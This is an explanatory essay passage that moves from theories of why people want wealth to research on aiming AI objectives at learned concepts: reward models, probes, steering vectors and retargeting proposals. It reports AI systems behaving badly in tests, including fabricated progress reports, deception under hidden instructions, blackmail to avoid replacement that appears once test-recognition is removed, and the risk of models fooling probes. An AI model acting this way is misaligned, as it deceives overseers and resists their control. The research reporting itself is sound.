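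An athlete can't know that she has won unless she understands the rules, so the displays connect an apparently innate movement to something she learned. A drive for rank requires the same kind of connection, but to a reward instead of a movement. The displays would favour Tyre if they were triggered by the thought of having beaten someone. But a winner also hears the crowd cheering and feels excited, and an innate circuit could respond to her excitement, or to her sense that the crowd is pleased with her, without access to the concept of victory.

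## How a drive for wealth could arise

Many people enjoy watching their savings grow, even when nobody praises them for it. They can't have inherited a detector for money, because money is only about 3,000 years old, which is too recent for much genetic adaptation to it (Lea and Webley 2006, *Money as tool, money as drug*). People who grew up without money also start using it quickly when they move somewhere that has it. Any inborn part of the wish to be rich must therefore come from something older than money.

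The journal published the article with commentaries by other researchers. One of them, Adrian Furnham, doubted that money motivates people as strongly as most of us suppose. He wrote that money at work prevents dissatisfaction more than it creates satisfaction. Lea and Webley replied with an experiment from 1953 in which patients hung from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They lasted about 45 seconds, or about 75 with strong urging or hypnosis. When the experimenter held out a five-dollar bill and promised it to anyone who beat their own record, they averaged 110 seconds. So money can be a powerful incentive, at least in a brief task, but the experiment doesn't show why.

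### What counts as wealth

Wealth is the total value of what someone owns. If a person has a quantity *q*ᵢ of thing *i*, and each unit would fetch a price *p*ᵢ, then their wealth is

*W* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + …

A farmer with 500 coins and 20 sheep worth 100 coins each has a wealth of 2,500 coins. Possession means control over particular things, such as the sheep. Consumption means using things up, so eating a sheep feeds the farmer but lowers his wealth by 100 coins. His rank depends on other people, so the same wealth might make him the richest man in one village and the poorest in the next.

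An innate circuit could perhaps respond to some quantities, such as a large pile of food. Prices are much harder to detect because they depend on what other people will pay. If the price of sheep halves, the farmer's wealth falls to 1,500, but his flock looks and smells the same.

Money makes the sum easier because it is a unit for measuring value. But money varies in appearance as much as other wealth does. Lea and Webley's examples range from woodpecker scalps to the memory of a bank's computer.

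### Money as a tool

According to what Lea and Webley call Tool Theory, people want money only because it buys other things they want, and only as far as it does. They compare money to a newspaper. Nobody inherits a desire for newspapers, but many animals seek information about their surroundings. Dogs, for example, put much effort into sniffing lampposts. If this theory is complete, the wish for wealth needs no drive of its own.

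The theory predicts that people's interest in a currency will follow its purchasing power, and it mostly does. Romanowich, Fantino and Stolarz-Fantino illustrate their commentary with a photograph of a German woman in 1923 using a pile of worthless marks as kindling. In countries with decades of high inflation, people lose interest in the local currency but stay very keen on dollars.

Lea and Webley list many findings that they think the theory can't explain. British people remembered the same coins as larger under their original names than under their decimal names, which were in use after a decade of inflation had reduced the coins' value. People also react partly to the number on a price tag or pay cheque, not only to what the money will buy. Young adults in Britain considered money an unsuitable present for their mothers, who could have spent it on exactly what they wanted, but found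 a book token with a fixed value much more acceptable.

These findings are weaker evidence than they seem. A coin's value could affect how people remember its size without changing how much they want it. Adjusting for inflation is difficult, so people might misjudge the value of money even if they want it purely as a tool. A present is supposed to show that the giver knows the recipient, and David Booth argues in his commentary that giving cash instead of something personal shows a lack of empathy. Cash can therefore be a bad present even if money is only a tool.

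An experiment with German students who smoked is harder to reconcile with Tool Theory. Markman and colleagues approached them after a long lecture during which they couldn't smoke. Half stayed in the room and drank coffee, which increased their craving, while the others drank coffee outside and smoked. The researchers then offered them raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs each. The prize, to be drawn a week later, was either three cartons of cigarettes or cash of about the same value.

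Craving made students slightly more likely to buy tickets for the cigarettes. It made them much less interested in the cash, and they rarely bought tickets for it, although the cash would have bought the same cigarettes. Markman and colleagues conclude that people don't treat money as a general tool when they have a strong immediate goal. That seems right, but the craving may just have stopped the students from thinking about other uses for the money. The result doesn't show that money had some other kind of appeal when they weren't craving a cigarette.

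### Money as a drug

Lea and Webley think Tool Theory is correct but incomplete, so they add a second theory, which they call Drug Theory. Morphine affects people because it happens to resemble a chemical the body makes, not because their ancestors benefited from taking it. Saccharin likewise tastes sweet without providing sugar's energy. A sexually explicit story arouses only someone who understands the words, so Lea and Webley call it a "cognitive drug". They think money is also a cognitive drug, which triggers an older motive through what people know about money, without providing the benefit for which the motive evolved.

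Calling stories and bank balances drugs doesn't explain the hardest step, which is how an innate circuit comes to respond to their meaning. Saccharin acts on taste receptors, whose signals arrive at a predictable place in the brain, but there is no such place for a story or a bank balance. Learned predictors could provide the connection, but then most of the explanation would come from them rather than from the comparison with drugs.

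Lea and Webley suggest two older motives. People can benefit from helping others who will help them in return, so natural selection may have made them enjoy trade, and money might give the feeling of a trade even when there isn't one. Children also like to play with small objects that they can hold and carry around, which coins happen to be. Lea and Webley consider this choice of motives the most speculative part of their theory, and the commentators mostly agreed:

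- George Ainslie asked why a love of trade or play would make coins look bigger, or make people ignore inflation.
- Don Ross and David Spurrett denied that anyone had found a brain region for trade. The studies that Lea and Webley cited had found a general ability to predict rewards.
- Federico Sanabria described pigeons that learned to cooperate with a computer that returned whatever treatment it got. They learned this only when each choice produced a signal that predicted the computer's response. Pigeons didn't evolve to trade with computers, so general learning can produce something like exchange.
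- Siegfried Dewitte argued that people who wanted balanced exchanges would dislike owing money as much as they dislike being owed it. But credit cards are very popular, while hardly anyone wants cards that they have to load with money first.

Dewitte thinks money satisfies a wish to be independent of other people. This explains saving much better than a love of trade does, since money in a savings account isn't being exchanged for anything. But independence is about as abstract as wealth, so an innate circuit would have just as much trouble detecting it.

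Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace proposed a way to test Drug Theory. If part of money's appeal doesn't depend on what it buys, people should overvalue things that resemble money but buy very little, such as air miles. People in Britain would pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth between £7 and £12. In New Zealand, the median person would pay NZ$50 for 1,000 points worth NZ$12.50 when exchanged for cheap tickets. Members of frequent-flyer schemes offered more than non-members, whose median was NZ$20.

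Kemp and Grace say that nobody has tested the idea rigorously. Some people may not have known what the points were worth. Members are more likely to have known, but a member who is 1,000 points short of a free flight has a good reason to pay extra for points.

### Money as a learned reward

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that money becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before other rewards. Food loses its appeal after a large meal, but money nearly always keeps some, because it has also come before warmth, entertainment and much else. Turner and Pope explain the appeal of praise in much the same way. Unlike Tool Theory, Skinner's account doesn't require people to reason about what money buys.

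The closest animal evidence comes from experiments with tokens. Natural History's *Pick from the Past* describes how John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale to operate a specially built slot machine. Wolfe (1936) and Cowles (1937) studied whether chimpanzees could distinguish tokens with exchange value from those without it, and how well tokens worked as rewards compared with food. According to Brosnan and de Waal (2005), these and later studies show that chimpanzees can relate a token to the value of the food it stands for, and that they respond similarly to the token and the food.

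The training links exchange very closely with food. In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, five monkeys each learned to use three kinds of token, which stood for foods they liked to different degrees. The researchers put 12 tokens of one kind in the monkey's compartment, held out a hand, and gave the monkey the matching food whenever it placed a token in the hand.

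Animals trained like this sometimes seem to enjoy the exchange itself. Natural History describes a monkey named Trader that wouldn't eat bread but still occasionally handed over the green chips that bought it. He also offered yellow chips, which bought nothing, usually when he had just eaten a lot of his favourite food. The crows and magpies in *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* sometimes pushed other objects through the wire when they had no tokens, although this had never earned them food. The researchers suspect that the birds had learned to associate food with handing something over and hadn't understood that the token stood for food.

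If these animals learn to like handing over tokens, that is almost the opposite of a drive for wealth, because they will end up with none. Some chimpanzees and capuchins can add up the values of different tokens, according to *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward*, but in other experiments monkeys failed to plan their use of tokens to get more later. The token studies therefore support Skinner's account of why money is attractive, but they don't explain why anyone would want a lot of it.

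Brain scans fit Skinner's account but, as with praise, they also fit the others. In his commentary, Harold Mouras describes a study of eight volunteers in which part of the striatum became active when they expected to win money, and more active for larger amounts. In another study, winning money in a game of chance activated some of the areas that cocaine activates in people addicted to it. Lea and Webley emphasise a third experiment, in which the prospect of immediate money activated areas associated with immediate reward, even though the participants got vouchers for an online bookshop and had to wait days for anything they ordered. They argue that money shouldn't have this effect if it is merely a tool. But the brain's response to a reward tends to move to the earliest reliable sign of it, so we would expect a voucher to produce a response before the books arrived.

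Russell Belk would go further than Skinner and leave biology out almost entirely. He thinks people learn to want money the same way they learn manners. Lea and Webley reply that, if so, people should be either much less interested in money or much better mannered. They add that money was probably invented independently fewer than 20 times but spread easily between societies, which suggests to them that it suits human nature. This is weak evidence, because money may have spread just because it is extremely useful.

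### An older motive to store things

Several commentators thought that Lea and Webley had overlooked a better explanation for the wish for wealth than trade or play. Booth and Paul Bouissac both proposed that this wish grows out of hoarding. Many animals store far more food than they currently need, which can save their lives when food becomes scarce. Hoarding doesn't always serve this purpose, since laboratory rats will even hoard blocks of wood.

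Hoarding is an attractive explanation because its targets can be so vague. Bouissac discusses a 2005 study by Anderson and colleagues of patients who began to collect useless objects compulsively after damage to the middle of the prefrontal cortex. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the drive to collect comes from deeper parts of the brain and that the damaged area normally restrains it. They also suggest that the brain assigns each item a value, and they see no sign that the genome specifies what people collect. An innate circuit of this kind could reward adding to a store, while learning determined what belonged in it.

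However, this account does not easily explain a drive for money that nobody can see or touch. A pile of coins might set off a circuit that evolved for piles of nuts, but a number on a screen would not. Booth answers that a miser can go through his fortune in his head, but then the circuit is responding to a learned concept, and its connection to that concept needs explaining. The animal examples are also mostly rodents and birds. Evidence of a similar drive in apes would make it more likely that humans inherited one.

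People who store things may also be afraid of running out. Kemp and Grace mention dogs that learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock and kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped. A dog that always jumps never finds out that it no longer needs to. Someone who has been poor, or has seen how poor people live, might keep saving for the same reason, because every year without poverty looks like a year in which the saving worked. Such saving can arise without an innate drive to hoard if a predictor learns to associate having no money with experiences that the genome can easily make unpleasant, such as hunger and cold.

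### Wealth as a sign of rank

People may also want to be rich because of how they would compare with others. Paul Jorion gives the example of a couple who buy a better television than their neighbours have, mainly to enjoy imagining the neighbours' envy. Wealth would then be a means to the sort of reward people get from admiration. Kevin Kniffin points to professional athletes who earn millions and still insist they are underpaid. He thinks they are at least partly arguing about their standing.

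Kniffin also describes the economist Robert Frank's work on pay within firms. Where colleagues work closely together, the best performers tend to earn less than standard economic models predict, and the worst performers earn more. Frank argues that the best performers accept lower pay in return for being at the top of the group, while the others receive extra money for being below them. If so, people value rank enough to give up money for it. However, Frank's explanation counts against the idea that people want money only for the rank it brings, because the lower performers give up rank to get money.

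The experiment with adjacent scanners suggested that the brain's response to pay depends partly on what other people get. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* describes a similar comparison in apes. Two bonobos in neighbouring rooms took turns handing back a plastic tube for food. In one condition both got the food they liked less, and in the other the partner got something better. The bonobos could see both buckets of food throughout, so an animal could react badly to the unequal treatment without any concept of wealth or even rank. It might just have been disappointed at not getting the better food it could see.

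If people want wealth because others will admire or envy it, as in Jorion's example, they have no reason to accumulate it in secret. But if people use their own wealth to estimate their rank, as Hanson suggests, secret wealth should satisfy them too, as long as they know roughly how much other people have.

### The miser who tells no one

Suppose a retired clerk lives on a small pension and keeps £400,000 in banknotes under the floor. He never spends any of it and has told nobody about it. He counts it every evening and is pleased when he can add another ten pounds. One night he hears on the radio that his notes stopped being valid at noon and that no bank will exchange them. The different accounts of the wish for wealth make different predictions about him, both before and after the news.

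| Why he wants money | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool | He saves only for needs that he expects or fears | He loses interest immediately |
| As a drug, through trade or play | He enjoys handling notes but has little reason to avoid spending them | He may still enjoy handling them |
| As a learned reward tied to the notes | His pleasure fades because he never buys anything | It continues to fade |
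| From a learned fear of poverty | He keeps saving | He becomes frightened and saves valid money |
| From a drive to store things | He keeps saving | He keeps the notes if the circuit responds to the pile |
| To show his rank | He has no reason to hide the money | He has no use for the notes |
| To estimate his rank | He keeps saving | His satisfaction disappears immediately |

His enjoyment of counting is the hardest thing for the simplest version of learned reward to explain. If each evening without a purchase removes a tenth of the banknotes' appeal, only 4% of it remains after 30 evenings. His pleasure could last for years if the predictor stopped learning while he counted, just as the girl in the earlier example could go on enjoying notes of praise that arrived without a smile.

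After the radio announcement, he no longer believes he is rich, but the banknotes look the same as they did that morning, and he hasn't tried to spend one and failed. A predictor that responded to the sight of the notes would still respond, while one that had learned to respond to the thought "I am rich" would stop at once. If he burns the notes that evening, his pleasure in them probably depended on the learned concept.

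People mostly behave as though the concept of wealth matters more to them than the banknotes. Lea and Webley report that people very quickly lose interest in a currency that has lost its value, though many anecdotes describe people who keep obsolete money. Romanowich and colleagues add that rewards usually influence behaviour only briefly after losing their value. So storing things for their own sake, or enjoying the feel of notes, is probably a small part of why most people want money.

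But misers might be an exception. The sociologist Georg Simmel thought that the miser doesn't secretly want other goods, because for him they all lead back to money. Ross and Spurrett reply that people who hoard money just to have it, rather than for security or status, are extremely rare. They are probably right, although they give no figures. Even a man who never touches his savings may be glad to know that he could pay for an operation, so the money is useful to him every day. A few genuine misers would show that people can come to want wealth apart from anything it does for them, but not that the desire usually starts out that way.

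The collapse of a currency is an imperfect test because it takes away purchasing power, security and standing at once. An online game with its own coins would let researchers remove them separately. They could close the shop for some players, so that coins bought nothing, and hide some players' totals from everyone else. If players value coins only for what they buy, they should stop collecting when the shop closes. If players want to impress others, they should lose interest when nobody else can see their totals. If they use coins to estimate their own rank, hidden coins should remain attractive while the game privately shows them how they compare with others, and become less attractive when it stops.

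Some players might keep collecting with the shop closed, the totals hidden and no comparison available. A drive to store things could explain this, but adults have also spent decades learning that more money is better than less, and could easily bring that habit into the game. Testing young children who haven't yet learned what money buys would be a better way to find out whether any of this persistence is inborn.

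## Aiming an AI's objective at a concept it has learned

AI developers have a similar problem when they want a system to pursue something it must first learn about. In Turner's example of an AI meant to value trees, nobody can say before training which parts of the network will represent trees.

But developers have a large advantage over a genome, because they can choose what to connect to a reward after the network has been trained. They can first show it thousands of pictures and sentences about trees and record the activity of every unit. They can also alter any connection and restore a saved copy if the change goes wrong. Evolution, however, had an enormous number of attempts, and nobody could build millions of powerful AIs and keep the ones that happened to value trees.

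Waiting for the AI to learn the concept is fairly easy with the language models behind today's chatbots. They learn from human writing, so they acquire a concept of trees whether or not anyone plans to use it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

When developers rely on rewards alone, an AI can learn the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the agents got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

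These agents make a mistake similar to that of the gosling that follows a boot, but for a different reason. The gosling's innate detector fires at the boot, so its training signal is wrong from the beginning. The agents' reward was correct in every training level, but it didn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level because the coin was always there. The agents are more like a gosling that never saw grass without its mother standing on it. In the earlier calculation, the connection from grass faded only because the gosling sometimes saw grass without her. Likewise, the agents ran past the coin much less often if it had been somewhere else in a few per cent of the training levels.

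In another of these games, agents got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they could never use.

### Training a reward model on examples

A programmer can easily write a test for whether a character has reached a coin, but not for whether a chatbot's answer is good. Developers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to recognise good answers:

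1. People read pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developers copy a language model and replace the part that scores every possible next word with a part that produces a single number.
3. They adjust this copy until the answers people preferred tend to get higher scores.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

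In the usual version of step 3, if two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the estimated probability that a person prefers the first is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) examines reward models by making use of how they compute the score. Let *h*ᵢ be the activity of unit *i* in the last layer and *w*ᵢ the strength of its connection to the score. Apart from a possible constant, the score is then

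*r* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

This is the same sum that gave the gosling's "mother" score, with human choices in place of an innate detector. So Byrnes's learned predictors are a fairly close biological counterpart to reward models. But developers usually let training change the whole copied network, not only the final connections.

That flexibility can cause trouble because such a network can fit a limited set of examples in many different ways, as *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose people's favourite answers about trees also happened to be long. The reward model might learn to score answers by their length, which would teach the chatbot to ramble. This is the coin problem again, except that now the reward itself is aimed at the wrong concept.

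### Using a probe as the reward

Prasad and colleagues at the company Goodfire tried to avoid this by starting from concepts that a model already has. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's internal activity. A probe is too simple to learn a complicated concept by itself, so it has to rely on what the model already represents.

Their aim was to make Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT invent fewer facts:

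1. Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000, on subjects such as law and biology. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches.
2. The researchers trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's answers and another to predict which of them Gemini would judge to be false.
3. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it, and then write a suitable reply.
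4. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, scored the withdrawals and the corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.
5. Gemma went through 360 steps of reinforcement learning with this reward.

The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma when it wrote 32 versions of each reply and used the probes to help choose one. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer mistakes in the first place. Another 13 came from the corrections and withdrawals themselves, and the remaining 35 came from inserting them while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted replies, made roughly 30% fewer false claims, so much of the benefit came from supervising the model rather than from changing its aims.

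Gemma's answers contained an average of 63.4 claims after training and 63.6 before, so it didn't achieve this by making fewer claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,800, while using Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000. However, Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so the 58% partly measures agreement with Gemini. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this concern.

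The probes were also better at identifying good replies than Gemma's own ratings. The researchers had untrained Gemma write 256 replies to each false claim, then chose the best either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate its replies from 1 to 10. The replies chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's internal activity therefore contained information about which replies were good that its ratings didn't reflect, so a developer who can read that activity doesn't have to rely on the model's self-reports.

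During training, the probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model being trained couldn't earn more reward by altering its own representations. Optimising a system against a readout can make the readout less reliable. Prasad and colleagues found that Gemma learned the intended behaviour rather than a way to fool the probes, but they say this could change with more training.

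The gosling's predictor, which stops learning after the sensitive period, is only partly like this arrangement. The predictor may stay the same, but the rest of the brain keeps changing, and a brain can't store a copy of itself as it was in infancy.

Other researchers have drawn rewards from internal activity in different ways. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including a method that trains a model using a score read from the last token of its own answer. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

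### Adding and removing concepts

Developers can also alter what a network represents while it is running, which they call steering. The activity of one layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. If *v* is the direction for "tree", scaled to length 1, then adding the concept means replacing *h* with

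*h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets how strongly to add it. Removing the concept means replacing *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*,

where *h* · *v* measures how much of the concept is already there.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used this method on character traits in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told a model to flatter the user, then told it not to, and took the difference between its average activity in the two cases. They called the result a persona vector. Adding the flattery vector made the model flatter people more, and subtracting it made the model flatter them less, although strong subtraction also made the model less capable. When they added the vector only during further training on examples that encourage flattery, the model ended up flattering less than it otherwise would have, presumably because the training no longer had to push it in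 that direction.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found directions for a whole vocabulary at once. They calculated how a tiny change in one layer's activity would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They then averaged this effect over a thousand passages of text:

*J* = 𝔼[∂*h*_final/∂*h*].

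A language model already contains a table *U* that turns the activity of its final layer into a score for each token. Multiplying *U* by *J* gives one direction per token in the earlier layer's activity. Shifting the activity in that direction can make the model more likely to say the token.

This method avoids the address problem by starting from the network's outputs. Developers know which output stands for the word "tree", and they can trace influences back from there. A genome can't do the same, because a brain has to learn its words too. The method also provides directions only for concepts that a single token can express.

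To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly two concepts were present, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activity alone. In one case, they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" showed up in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, swaps produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

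One direction can also serve several purposes, though less reliably. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. In 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

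These swaps mostly change a model's beliefs rather than its goals. Another test came closer to motivation. The model read that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and then had to choose between A and B. Words such as "repeat" were active after the happy result and "switch" after the sad one, and swapping them reversed the model's choice.

The closest biological counterpart is probably the experiment in which researchers stimulated chicks' brains at a certain rate, and the chicks later approached a light that flashed at that rate. In both cases, though, an experimenter supplied the pattern from outside.

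### Training a model to think of honesty

Gurnee and colleagues also used training to make concepts come up unprompted. They collected 10,000 unfinished tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5, some of which involved misconduct, and interrupted each with a question such as what the most honest next step would be. They trained the model to reply with a short reflection based on principles from what Anthropic, its developer, calls Claude's constitution. They trained it only on the reflection, so it never practised behaving honestly in the task itself.

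The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In the fabrication test, it had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. In the deception test, it had a professional role with hidden instructions to mislead the user. The table shows the average dishonesty score, from 0 for openly admitting the problem to 1 for full deception. The last two rows show the scores when the researchers removed the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", which had become more active after training.

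| Version of Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fabrication test | Deception test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, with the directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, with the directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the fabrication test, removing the directions undid most of the improvement but had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the concepts caused the improvement. The deception test is less clear, because removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive and undid only part of the improvement.

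This may be the closest current result to aiming a model at a learned concept, but it could work more like a reminder than a new desire. Someone who thinks about honesty at the right moment will often behave more honestly without caring more about it.

Removing a concept can also reveal what good behaviour depended on. In a test where an AI assistant could try to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13 of 180. Some of its restraint had therefore come from recognising a test. A developer who rewarded good behaviour in such tests might teach the model to behave well when it recognises a test, rather than to avoid blackmail because it is wrong, much as the agents learned to run to the end of the level.

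### Retargeting the search

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed skipping the reward and changing what a system plans for. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he assumes that an AI will learn concepts much like ours, and that it will contain a general search process which can look for ways to reach many different goals. Developers would then do three things:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue.
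2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

If this worked for Turner's AI, the developer would locate "many healthy trees" in the world model and connect it to the planner. Tyre thinks evolution achieved roughly this arrangement for status. Wentworth thinks the goal may not exist as a single concept, so developers might have to compose it from the AI's other concepts. He thinks they would probably also have to redo the rewiring as training continued. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values".

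The proposal is attractive because it would replace the problem of getting a system to adopt a goal with that of finding two things inside it, which sounds easier. It wouldn't help developers choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Critics mostly doubted that a trained system would have a search process that anyone could retarget to a new goal. No system can examine every possible plan. If it generates ten plans and picks the best, most of the intelligence lies in generating them. If a forestry AI has learned to think of ten profitable ways to sell timber, making it pick the plan that is best for trees would only get the least destructive of the ten. Another critic pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has specialised knowledge of which positions tend to win. That knowledge would help little if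 someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible.

Wentworth replied that a general planner can work out new shortcuts for a new goal. To find a way through a maze, for example, it can first ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, which works wherever the exit is. He also argued that people retarget their own planning all the time. Within a couple of years, one acquaintance of his had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, handle neighbours' complaints and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. This shows that a learned system can plan for very different goals, but not that the planner is separate enough from everything else for someone to rewire it. Wentworth also thinks that people mostly act out of habit.

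The proposal also needs very good tools for seeing inside a network. One critic noted that a partial view is still useful for monitoring, because it might reveal reasoning about making a pathogen. A partial view isn't enough for retargeting. Swaps that fail in 30% of trials might be good enough for research, but hardly for setting the goal of a powerful AI.

### Setting the value of a concept by hand

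Byrnes's 2023 plan is for a future AI that learns in roughly the way he thinks the brain does. It would have a world model and a separate part that gives each thought a value, which determines whether the AI finds the thought appealing. The developers would train the AI until it had learned a concept such as "human flourishing" and find the activity that represents it. They would then change the connections from that activity to give the concept a very high value. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* calls the plan unusually specific and practical.

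To see how this would affect decisions, suppose that a thought combines several concepts. If *a*ᵢ is the share of the thought that concept *i* makes up and *v*ᵢ is that concept's value, the thought is worth

*V* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …

Suppose the concept "tree" has a value of 10 and every other concept has a value of 0. If "tree" makes up half of the thought "plant an orchard", that thought is worth 5. If it makes up a tenth of "buy a spade for the orchard", that thought is worth 1. The AI would be drawn to anything that involves trees.

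But "cut down every tree" also involves trees, so this simple sum would make it appealing too. Byrnes thinks imagining a thing's destruction works like two thoughts in a row, one with the thing and one without it, and that the drop in value would make the whole idea unpleasant. He admits he hasn't settled the details.

Byrnes acknowledges other problems with the plan. Developers could look for the right activity by seeing what becomes active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but they might find the concept of a person saying those words instead. They would need to check when else the activity occurs and what it connects to. If everything else had a value of zero, the AI might also neglect to recharge its batteries unless it worked out each time why that mattered. Byrnes suggests letting the AI's old values fade gradually while the means to its new goal acquire value. But the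 AI could then come to value those means for themselves, as people may do with money. The developers would also have to make the change after the AI understands the concept but before it can stop them.

The biological counterpart is a predictor that has learned to respond strongly to one concept. Byrnes compares it to a person who becomes obsessed with the moon after hearing someone they greatly admire rave about it. A brain has to learn such a connection, whereas the developers would set it directly.

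Nobody has tried the plan, since the kind of AI it was designed for doesn't exist. Byrnes has also become more worried about it. In *My AGI safety research*, written at the end of 2025, he says it has "severe issues" that may or may not be solvable. He mainly worries that the developers would set the value once, while the AI would keep learning and could change the concept they had aimed at.

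## What evolved drives show about aiming AI objectives

Most people keep caring about their friends, children and pets as their understanding of the world changes. Some AI researchers take this as evidence that it must be possible to aim an AI at a learned concept.

### The hopeful argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People reliably come to value certain abstract things that they had to learn about, such as friendship, family and their own reputation.
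2. The genome brings this about without finding those concepts in anyone's brain.
3. AI developers have at least the genome's means, because they can choose an AI's learning rules, its rewards and what it experiences.
4. So developers can aim an AI at a concept of their choice.

Turner and Pope started from the standard puzzle of how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Other researchers had imagined an idealised AI with unlimited computing power and asked how to find carbon atoms in its world model. Turner and Pope compared this to telling a friend who has lost his phone to search one exact set of map coordinates. They pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so researchers can study how a genome and a childhood lead to that.

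On this view, the second premise is good news for AI developers. If the genome can't locate concepts, crude rewards and learning must be enough to produce human values, and developers may not need to locate concepts either.

Critics objected that human kindness is too unreliable to copy. Pope answered that the principles behind it could still be useful, just as the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton. He also found the variation between people encouraging. He argued that picking the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), and that people would hardly differ if kindness were already near its limit. But this assumes that somebody can tell who is kindest, and an AI that understood the test could behave kindly just until it had passed.

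Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He thinks people who cite contraception as evolution's failure are focusing on a detail. If success means copying genes, he says, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence usually made animals stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other clever species. But he acknowledges that we wouldn't be here to consider the question if we had died out that way.

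The "sharp left turn" is the worry that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to carry over. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that human abilities leapt ahead for reasons specific to evolution. Natural selection changes genes slowly, but it produced brains that learn far faster. AI training changes the network directly, so he sees no reason to expect the same gap.

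### Choosing the target beforehand

One critic of Cannell objected that natural selection mostly favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not the largest total number of genes. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours have, but every copy makes the whole species slightly less fertile. The gene will still spread, even if the species dies out. People often knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species. The critic's other objection is harder to answer. If we define a search's goal as whatever extreme result it produced, no search can ever fail.

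A reader made a similar point about Tyre's claim that evolution aimed people at status. The reader argued that any system that has reflected on its goals will probably show some stable pattern in them, and that the hard part is choosing the pattern in advance. Tyre agreed that developers would have failed if their AI robustly pursued something other than what they intended. Turner also expects AIs to come to care about some part of the real world by default, and thinks the challenge is getting them to care about a specific part.

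As a rough illustration, suppose that a set of crude rewards makes an animal value one of 1,000 learned concepts, all equally likely, and that valuing any of 200 of them would help it reproduce. Evolution then produces a useful result one time in five, while a developer who wants one particular concept gets it one time in 1,000. With 5,000 attempts, the developer's chance of getting it at least once rises to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Evolution could continue through thousands of failures because a failure was usually just an animal with few descendants. Developers can also experiment freely on small models, but they might not get a second attempt with an AI powerful enough to overcome human control.

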